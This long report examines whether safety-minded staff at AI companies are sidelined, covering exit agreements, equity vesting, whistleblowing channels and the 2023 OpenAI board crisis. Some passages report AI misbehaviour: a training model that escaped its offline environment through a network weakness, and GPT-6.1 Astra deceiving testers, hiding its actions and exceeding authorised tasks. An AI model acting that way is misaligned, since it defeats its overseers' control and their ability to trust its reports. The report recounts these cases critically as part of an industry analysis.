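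Kwon gave his reasons to the whole company, as a manager who takes dissent seriously should. Yet a researcher with bad news about jobs could reasonably expect trouble publishing it. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for talk of its downsides. So an employee might be free to post that AI could kill everyone, which does the company little harm because it has already conceded as much, and still struggle to publish a study that might upset customers or regulators.

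### Slower training and a withheld model

Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, taking up an idea that safety-minded staff had been pressing on him. He added that some rivals might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's top scientist, had recently written that AI companies should be "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". OpenAI also said it had already slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns.

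Later that month OpenAI halted much more of its work. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company ended the training run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

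On 28 September OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

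According to Jain, OpenAI had made Astra less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. An engineer who wanted a more persistent model was therefore asking for a real improvement, and a tester who objected could show her exactly what risk it brought. People who believe in open debate say a launch review works roughly like this, and in this case the company gave up a launch.

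A sceptic could point out that a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, because it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference the day after it shelved Astra. It was also under heavy scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. Commercial judgement and outside pressure may have influenced the decision as much as anything its safety staff said.

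Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had already urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. The withheld model is better evidence of influence than the promise at the staff meeting, because OpenAI gave up something it wanted, whereas the promise depended on what its rivals did.

### An engineer's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer with no stake in the dispute over safety, may be the most useful witness for the open-debate view. His *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes the year or so he spent at the company from May 2024, part of it building Codex, its coding agent. He left without a grievance and thought he might go back.

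French-Owen wrote that safety at OpenAI was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's online critics. He said many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as a model seeking power or an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself). He thought most of the work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it.

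He found the company meritocratic and said "the best ideas do tend to win." In his account, leaders rose because they had good ideas and carried them out, and skill at office politics mattered less than elsewhere. Senior executives regularly joined discussions on the company's Slack, and everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. If this is accurate, a tester with a good argument should have had a fair chance of persuading someone.

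But French-Owen was judging ideas about what to build. Small groups at OpenAI often started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. This helps someone with a prototype more than someone who wants to stop a project, because stopping it means persuading people already committed to it. French-Owen's own team built and launched Codex in seven weeks, often working until 11 p.m. or midnight. He was proud of that pace and doesn't mention anyone asking the team to slow down.

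French-Owen also warned readers not to assume that everyone at OpenAI thought alike. Teams differed a great deal, and the longer people had been there, the more they tended to see it as a research laboratory or a nonprofit "for good". His account therefore doesn't contradict Jan Leike's. Leike worked on the control of future systems, which French-Owen agrees was not the company's focus.

### Anthropic, where worry is ordinary

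Many employees at Anthropic fear a catastrophe. After Coxon resigned, one of his former colleagues wrote that he had taken "the group chat public" and called that a good thing. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) estimates that about one in four employees had signed the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had also signed it, and the company endorsed it. It would be odd to use "doomer" as an insult there, since the word describes so many employees and some of their bosses.

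Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left anyway. Anthropic staff who agree that AI is dangerous still have to decide whether to build it, and someone who wants to stop can lose that argument to colleagues who share her fears. That may be less humiliating than being mocked, but the company keeps building AI.

### Achiam and the "one red line"

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who counts himself among the people who care about AGI risk, told the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 that they were making "a serious error". His thread on X, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #8*, contains the most detailed argument by an insider that safety staff can damage their own standing.

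Achiam thought the spirit of the letter was sensible, and he wanted whistleblowers to have some protection. He objected to the request to protect staff who publicly share confidential information. He wrote that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous" even when people meant well, and that the policy would let safety staff make them "at will, based on their own judgement". He would have accepted a narrower request to protect staff who discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

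Achiam also worried about trust. Staff who feared AGI had always been free to say so in public, he argued, and they talked constantly about "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. He said company leaders had supported this, although much about the business gave them reason not to. In return, staff had to respect "just one red line", which was to keep the company's secrets. If they announced that they might scuttle a launch or denounce it later whenever they felt morally obliged to, product staff would stop inviting them to meetings.

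Achiam expected colleagues to exclude safety staff from sensitive discussions, which is close to what people who complain of sidelining describe, but he thought the safety staff would be to blame. A product manager who shuts out a reviewer for fear of a leak may respect the reviewer's technical judgement, but the reviewer still loses influence.

The signatories had a good answer to part of this. They accepted in the letter that once a company had an adequate anonymous procedure, staff should take their concerns there first, so they were not asking for permission to leak at will. Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, said they wanted a fallback because a team might have too little time to carry out the company's own safety framework and nobody to tell except the company. However, even thezvi, who sympathised with the signatories, thought the request about confidential information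 went too far.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She said colleagues there had sought to include her in launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she could delay or stop a launch. She said they did so because they didn't want to launch with a serious problem and "they trust me to be reasonable". Her experience supports Achiam's belief that trust matters, but it also suggests that a reviewer can be known for blocking launches and still be invited. However, she is only one person, at a company where caution is common.

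Achiam's claim that there was only one red line did not convince thezvi. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described other pressures in a separate comment about OpenAI's exit agreements. She wrote that a company could punish critics informally by being less keen to collaborate with them, enforcing secrecy rules more strictly against them, or making life harder for their colleagues. She said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few people they trusted. Barnes didn't name anyone in that passage who had been punished this way. But informal penalties are hard to detect, so Achiam might have worked beside people who feared them without knowing it.

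### Vague warnings and a closed circle

Platformer complained in June 2024 that the OpenAI whistleblowers gave few specifics. In the New York Times article that accompanied their letter, Kokotajlo's only concrete allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also criticised such letters for having "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like in practice". Colleagues who read one learn that its signatories are afraid without learning what to do differently in their own work.

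Platformer acknowledged that the open letter probably lacked detail because the signatories had promised to keep the company's secrets, and the facts that would have made their case convincing were often ones they could not disclose. Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for a vague complaint made inside the company, where the tester and the engineer can usually look at the same results. Engineers who had seen only the public letters may have thought the private case lacked detail too.

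By 2026 some warnings were much more precise. Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor how its models behave, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside experts. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out," according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Specific requests are easier to agree to, and outsiders can check later whether the company has done what it said.

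Another complaint is that safety researchers mostly listen to one another. Transformer describes a field whose researchers built their own institutions, post much of their work on the forum LessWrong, and often skip the journals and conferences where outsiders would review it. The reasons non-academic researchers gave David Krueger, the Montreal professor, for skipping these venues were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods.

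A group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They argue that in both cases a tight-knit group badly wanted a particular result and may have read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An engineer who knows about such criticism could discount a safety researcher's finding in good faith, but she would be wrong to discount it because of who the researcher's friends were, without looking at the experiment.

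Researchers in the field answer that formal review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies scheming, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers across machine learning now post papers before review, so safety researchers are not unusual in doing so. The companies also decide which of their own results the public may see, so they are poorly placed to complain about a lack of outside scrutiny.

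### LeCun and Zuckerberg

Some of the most senior people in the industry oppose the cautious camp. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he criticised people with major fears about its rapid development. He called them "doomers" and said their "misplaced sense of urgency reveals an extremely distorted view of reality", according to Sherry in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. LeCun also argued that it made no sense to rush to control a machine more intelligent than people when nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for one more intelligent than a house cat.

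LeCun's scientific standing makes it hard to dismiss him as a salesman, and a Meta engineer who agreed with him in 2024 could have given respectable reasons. But LeCun combined those reasons with an insult. The urgency he criticized also looks less misplaced now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment and attacked a real company, even if those agents are less intelligent than a cat.

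Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a political argument in The Wall Street Journal on the day the petition appeared in July 2026. He wrote that he found it puzzling that so many people building AI talked of doom. Huxiu reports that he considered it dangerous in itself to believe that AI is safe only if a very few people control it. Other critics suspected the leading companies of asking for a slowdown because open models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with theirs. People who want caution can reply that a risk may be real even if a company profits from talking about it.

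Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had hired from OpenAI as Meta's chief scientist, signed the petition that Zuckerberg seemed to rebuke in his article. Zhao wrote that AI was advancing at a speed society might not be ready for. Someone as senior and sought-after as Zhao could disagree with the chief executive in public, but that is little evidence that an ordinary Meta engineer could.

### The board crisis of November 2023

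Until November 2023, most OpenAI staff could see the quarrel over safety as an argument among specialists. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the most senior figure on the cautious side, voted to dismiss him, as did Helen Toner, who studied AI policy. Staff and the public heard little more about the reasons.

The directors would not explain themselves even to the company's executives. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting at which Mira Murati and others gave them 30 minutes to explain the decision, resign, or watch the executive team quit. Staff then wrote a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. In it, they complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The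 directors may have meant this literally, since the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI existed to benefit humanity, but employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company would have found it alarming.

About 500 people signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman was back in his post within days.

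Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, didn't sign the letter. He later said that there had been pressure to sign, and that he agreed the board should resign but wanted the letter to call for an independent replacement. In *OpenAI #8*, which includes his account, thezvi argues that if employees signed to protect themselves, the near-unanimous total is weak evidence of what they believed. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

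Greg Brockman, who resigned in solidarity with Altman, remembers staff supporting the revolt enthusiastically. In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, he describes people leaving the office, cancelling their Thanksgiving plans and crowding into backyards to give speeches about what to do next. He said so many tried to sign the petition at once that they briefly crashed Google Docs. Brockman had just lost his board seat and gained a great deal from the revolt, which may have biased his account, but people don't usually cancel holiday plans because they feel obliged to.

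Both accounts could be true of different people. The first 500 signed before anyone knew how the revolt would end, so their signatures are better evidence of real support than the later ones. By Monday night only 23 names were missing, and anyone who held out would have been conspicuous. Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. The letter shows that most staff wanted Altman back or were unwilling to be seen opposing his return, but it doesn't show what they thought about the pace of AI development.

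Some safety researchers must have signed, since even Kokotajlo's estimate of about 30 people working on AGI safety exceeds the number of employees who didn't. Yet Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, the company questioned him about the Superalignment team's "loyalty" and about what he had done during the crisis. If he remembers this correctly, someone at OpenAI had come to see the team as a political faction. There is less evidence about what ordinary colleagues thought, but they had just seen directors whom people associated with caution nearly destroy the company for reasons they wouldn't explain, and some of them probably became warier of the safety camp.

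People who wanted caution had strong grounds to reply that the board had acted over Altman's honesty, not over safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. If that is right, a researcher who wanted two more weeks of tests had no more to do with the board's decision than any other employee.

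But honesty and safety were hard to separate. The directors complained, among other things, that Altman had misinformed them about which GPT-4 features the safety committee had approved. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman also lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. A director could object mainly to the lying and still care about it because the lies involved safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, four months later, long after its staff had taken sides.

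### False alarms and harm that never happens

Colleagues may also have stopped listening because earlier warnings seemed exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was much less capable than the chatbots that followed, and people who think the industry raises false alarms still cite the episode.

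Withholding GPT-2 was company policy, so the episode doesn't show that a few cautious employees had misled everyone else. OpenAI knew less in February than it did by November, and delaying a research model did it little harm. Its fear of misuse looks premature and somewhat overdone, but it wasn't silly, since some of that misuse did come later. By 2024 OpenAI was reporting covert influence operations that used its products, though Platformer wrote that there "simply wasn't much there".

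Even a very good reviewer will raise many false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a company plans 40 launches, of which 4 are hazardous, and a reviewer objects to 90% of the hazardous launches and 20% of the safe ones. On average she makes 3.6 correct objections and 7.2 needless ones, so two in three of her objections look wrong afterwards. The needless objections outnumber the correct ones because there are nine times as many safe launches as hazardous ones.

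Whether she should keep objecting depends on what delays and accidents cost. Assume that every objection delays a launch and every correct one prevents an accident. Her objections then cause 10.8 delays and prevent 3.6 accidents, or three delays for each accident prevented. They are worth making if an accident costs more than three delays. If a delay costs a million dollars and a serious accident costs fifty million, the company should be very glad to have her, even if the product team finds her tiresome.

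She could improve her reputation by speaking up only when she was surer of herself. If she then objected to half of the hazardous launches and 5% of the safe ones, she would make 2 correct objections and 1.8 needless ones. Fewer than half would look wrong, so her colleagues would probably think better of her. But the number of hazardous launches she didn't object to would rise from 0.4 to 2. The company would have 7 fewer delays and 1.6 more harms, which is a bad trade if one harm is worse than about 4.4 delays.

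By the same arithmetic, her colleagues can fairly complain about a reviewer who objects to everything. That reviewer would catch all 4 hazards but cause 40 delays, or ten for each harm averted, and nobody could tell from her objections which launches to worry about. Engineers can therefore reasonably ask how a reviewer reached her view and how often she has been right. Nobody can show such a record for warnings of human extinction, because extinction can happen only once and no one would survive to record it. Those warnings have to rest on theory and on smaller failures that seem to support it.

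In practice, even the careful reviewer's correct objections may get her no credit. If managers delay a hazardous launch and engineers fix the fault, nothing bad happens, which is also the result of delaying a safe launch. Her colleagues remember missing the date in both cases, so all 10.8 objections can look needless. She is better off when tests expose the fault, as they did with Astra, because she can show people what the model did. She has no such evidence when she warns about how a model might behave a year after release. A delay also sets back the product team at once, whereas much of the harm from a bad launch would fall on people outside the company.

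## The view that money, contracts and careers matter more than colleagues' opinions

Some people think that cautious employees at AI companies keep quiet mostly because they could lose their jobs, their shares or their chances of working elsewhere, and only a little because of labels and ridicule. Such losses could deter even a reviewer who doesn't mind what the product team thinks of her. They argue that a company can silence her without anyone being rude, by paying her largely in shares that she receives only if she stays, having her sign contracts that limit what she may say, and continuing to hire people who worry less than she does.

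Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in 2026 over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. In October she told the BBC that "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. She didn't mention mockery in the remarks reported there.

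### How vesting works

Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or options to buy them. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay. Employees accept a relatively low salary at first in return for shares that could be worth millions years later. In May 2024, when OpenAI was worth about $80 billion, the news site Vox reported that its staff often expected to earn most of their money from equity.

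A company that grants an employee shares hands them over in stages, and those that have become hers have "vested". A common schedule in Silicon Valley lasts four years and starts with a one-year "cliff", before which nothing vests. Suppose an engineer joins on those terms with a grant worth $2 million. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets none of it. After 12 months a quarter, or $500,000, vests at once, and the rest follows in 36 monthly instalments of about $41,700. After 18 months she has $750,000 in vested shares and $1.25 million still to vest.

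If she resigns at that point, she gives up the $1.25 million. She would normally lose the same amount if her manager dismissed her, so a quarrel over a launch could be very expensive even if every other engineer took her side. If the share price doubles, the potential loss rises to $2.5 million. Many employers add new grants as the old ones vest, so she may always have unvested shares to lose.

She would normally keep the vested $750,000, because staff regard vested shares as pay they have already earned. But she may have trouble selling the shares. A Google employee can sell on the stock market, but people with shares in a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. If the company can choose who takes part, it has some power over people who left years ago.

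### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its control over equity to stop former staff criticising it. Departing employees received termination papers that included a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising it for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would have breached it, according to Vox's first report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog.

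In a separation letter, OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which it called "units". In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to read them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI offered people only pay they had already earned in return for their silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

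Most former employees gave in and signed. One refused and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then made a different threat, that he could not sell his units in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units, so OpenAI could have truthfully said that it had not taken anyone's equity, but he might have waited years for a chance to sell them.

The incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity went further, allowing OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. This clause mattered to current staff too. If OpenAI had dismissed the engineer with the $2 million grant, she could have lost all of it, including the $750,000 she thought was safely hers.

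Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published the incorporation papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023, and a separation letter signed by Kwon. Executives often sign long documents without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man was lying. But when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

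### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million. At the time, a user called simeon_c had suggested on the forum LessWrong that donors compensate Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote there that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself, and added that they were doing fine. If both figures are right, refusing would have reduced the family's wealth from about $2.35 million to about $350,000.

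His refusal gave him only limited freedom to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still bound him. He could say that the company was reckless but could not necessarily reveal the evidence. Even after giving up a fortune for the right to speak, he also hesitated for reasons that evidently had nothing to do with money. He wrote that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say yet and was "a bit scared of media attention".

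In the same discussion, one commenter argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably be ineligible for leadership posts in AI safety. Another, who had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, defended ordinary ones but agreed that a secret non-disparagement agreement should disqualify people from jobs in which others might read their silence as approval. A researcher leaving OpenAI could therefore lose the respect of other safety researchers by signing, so pressure from peers would have favoured speaking, even though she could lose her equity by refusing to sign.

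### What OpenAI changed

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to a CNBC report that NBC Los Angeles carried. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard papers. The promise covered Kokotajlo's units too, so he seems to have risked the money without losing it.

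Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees, except those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Vox also wanted OpenAI to promise never to exclude critics from tender offers. A spokesperson had said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addresses the concerns of people who joined a rival more directly than those of people who denounced the company.

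OpenAI's retreat removed a financial threat but did nothing directly about colleagues' opinions, so it gives some indication of how much the old terms had mattered. *openai exodus* reports that William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team on 15 February 2024 without explaining why, and answered "no comment" when people asked. On 4 June, 12 days after OpenAI's message, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name. One would expect this sequence if the contract had kept him quiet, though he may have wanted time to think, and the closure of his old team in May may have angered him.

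OpenAI's promise to former staff did not protect signatories who still worked at the companies. They had jobs and unvested shares to lose, which may be why some people signed anonymously.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Liguori said that by speaking to the BBC she was breaking a similar promise, which in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Her interview prompted DeepMind staff in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, the title of George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post, which reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, reported in November 2026 that staff wanted Google to release them from the clause so that they could warn the public about AI's risks.

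NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one of the two as saying, "The public wants to know and deserves to know." Both asked the Post for anonymity because they feared action from the company. They and their colleagues had criticised the clause in front of one another on a platform that Google runs. If they had mainly feared colleagues' disapproval, they would more likely have kept quiet there.

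On 30 October a Google executive responded by telling staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that, for new hires, Google had recently removed the part of the clause that applies after they leave. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. The employees want it to, because a later executive could go back on an informal assurance.

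Much of the clause may be unenforceable, because British whistleblowing law overrides contract terms that would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest. One employee told the Post that if Google couldn't enforce the ban, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may simply have reused old contract language without thinking about it, as companies often do. The clause could intimidate people either way. An engineer who wanted to criticise Google would have to pay a lawyer to find out how much of it was valid, and she might decide it was easier to say nothing. One of the LessWrong commenters had noticed the same effect among people with confidentiality agreements, who found the law so unclear that they told outsiders almost nothing about their employers.

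Andreas Kirsch publicly criticized the ban after resigning from DeepMind in October over Google's military work. On X, he posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He complained that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Researchers were studying these pressures before most of the current disputes began, mainly by interviewing responsible-AI staff, whose job is to prevent harms such as bias and breaches of privacy. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Their interviewees described companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, held nobody clearly accountable for ethical problems, and rewarded staff for other work. Someone who spent a month making a product fairer might get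 little credit for it at her next performance review.

Ali, Christin and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed about two dozen people who had tried to put a company's stated principles into practice. They found three obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. The company had adopted the principles, but individual employees had to push for them at personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups.

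*It's about power* (2023), by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, covers software engineers more broadly, drawing on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Most knew what troubled them but often lacked the power to act on it, partly because of what their employers rewarded and partly because their own circumstances were precarious. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job has much more to fear from a dispute than a well-known researcher with savings.

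These studies support the view that incentives and insecurity can keep people quiet even when nobody is hostile to them. They are weaker evidence about frontier companies in 2026, because the interviewees worked across the technology industry, mostly on harms that were already happening, and few would have held equity worth millions. The personal risks they describe are also not only financial, since an ethics specialist who keeps delaying launches loses colleagues' goodwill, which she needs for her next request.

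### Surveys of why staff keep quiet

In a more recent survey, run by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in October 2026, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 42% of those who had kept quiet said they did so because they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% because they feared losing equity or vesting. Each reason was given by about a third of all respondents.

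The survey is little help in understanding OpenAI or Anthropic unless many respondents worked there, and "AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher training a frontier model to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping site. The question also combined concerns about safety with concerns about capability and accuracy. An engineer who didn't mention that a sales presentation exaggerated her product would count as silent, even if she had never worried about safety. And because the question covered only people who kept quiet because speaking up felt professionally risky, it left out those who were unsure of their facts or thought nobody would listen.

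Even with an excellent sample, the gap between 42% and 40% would be too small to show whether blacklisting or lost equity mattered more.

AIWI, the organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed a survey that addresses the question much more directly. It is open only to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops them from speaking up, which channels they could use and how their companies handle concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not rank the companies.

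The method of AIWI's survey shows how hard such research is. Respondents needn't name their employer, so AIWI uses other checks, such as trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. It also promises to collect no metadata, yet says on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. That may be harmless, but a frightened employee who noticed it might close the page, and the survey would miss the people AIWI most needs to hear from. Staff with a grievance may be keener than others to answer a whistleblowing group, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

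### Internal reporting channels

Companies say worried staff can report concerns internally. Google, for example, pointed DeepMind's researchers to dedicated channels for reaching senior leaders. Kirsch says he had already objected in September 2026 to the lifetime clause, using a formal procedure, and that nothing changed.

Outsiders know little about how well these channels work. AIWI rated six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) on how much they disclose. All six acknowledged having a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published one, after the dispute over its exit agreements. None had published results such as the number of reports or what happened to the people who made them. Because the rating covers only openness, a company with an excellent but secret system would score badly. The rating may also be out of date, since by the time Transformer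 assessed the subject, Anthropic had said it would release its own policy.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found OpenAI's whistleblowing policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Most staff were employed "at will", so under American law the company could dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose large future payouts if it did. A promise not to retaliate protects employees less if they would have to prove the company's motive afterwards. According to AIWI, a review of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing arrangements in the Netherlands placed Google's among the bottom three.

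AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the whistleblowing training, so an employee might attract suspicion just by finding out how to complain. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection and doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so although such fears exist, we can't tell from these remarks how common they are.

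Companies have some reason to want an internal reporting channel that people trust. A 2020 study at George Washington University, which AIWI cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Better reporting may not have caused the difference, since well-run firms may attract more reports, but few complaints don't prove that a company is healthy.

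Even a good whistleblowing channel might not suit much of what safety-minded staff want to say. Whistleblowing systems deal best with misconduct, such as falsifying a test or skipping a required review. A tester who thinks a launch should wait two more weeks often just disagrees with a decision her managers had the authority to make, and an investigator could find that they followed every rule.

### Hiring, departure and habit

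Some people in this camp think that who joins and leaves a company matters more than contracts. Cautious employees can keep their views and still be outnumbered by new colleagues, and OpenAI's growth shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of its 770 employees in November 2023 (231 people) were safety-minded and that everyone stayed. If one in ten of the 3,730 people who joined later was also safety-minded, OpenAI would have 604 such employees in 2026, more than twice as many as before, but they would make up only 13% of its 4,500 staff.

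Departures would make little difference to that total. If half of the original 231 left and OpenAI replaced them with the same mix of recruits, the share would fall only a little further, to 11%. A headcount understates the damage when senior people leave, as Ilya Sutskever's case showed. But in a company growing this fast, hiring probably affects the general mood more than departures do.

There is little direct evidence about whom the companies choose to hire. OpenAI needed the product and sales staff it hired after ChatGPT, and they may worry about AI as much as anyone. Hiring also doesn't always make a company's staff less cautious. Anthropic's reputation attracts people who fear a catastrophe, which may be one reason about a quarter of its staff signed the July 2026 petition.

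There is better evidence on departures. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels both announced in September 2026 that they had left Google DeepMind, where they had worked on AGI safety. DNA India's *AI can kill us all* (2026) quotes Engels as saying that he had enjoyed the work and had chosen METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, over offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because of how dangerous he thought the technology was. Chughtai, who called himself "extremely concerned", planned to help more people work on reducing the risk. In the posts the article quotes, neither complained that colleagues had treated him badly. Their departures left DeepMind's remaining staff slightly less worried on average, unless the company replaced them with people who were just as worried.

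Engels's offers also show that safety work had not made him unemployable. Skilled researchers are scarce, which gives them some power over their employers. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit people. If he is right, staff can push a company towards caution by threatening to resign. But the threat works best for people with other offers, and anyone who carries it out loses her say in the company's later decisions.

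Staff who remain may change in less visible ways. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more siloed and harder to influence, and that constant reorganisations at some AI companies made the problem worse, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. A researcher who sees only her own part of a project gradually stops asking about the rest because she no longer knows enough to object, and after a few years she might think of this as minding her own business.

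Not everyone gets used to it. While working as an alignment engineer at OpenAI, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe said on camera in one of Palisade's videos that the companies, including OpenAI, were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded".

### Whether money and reputation can be separated

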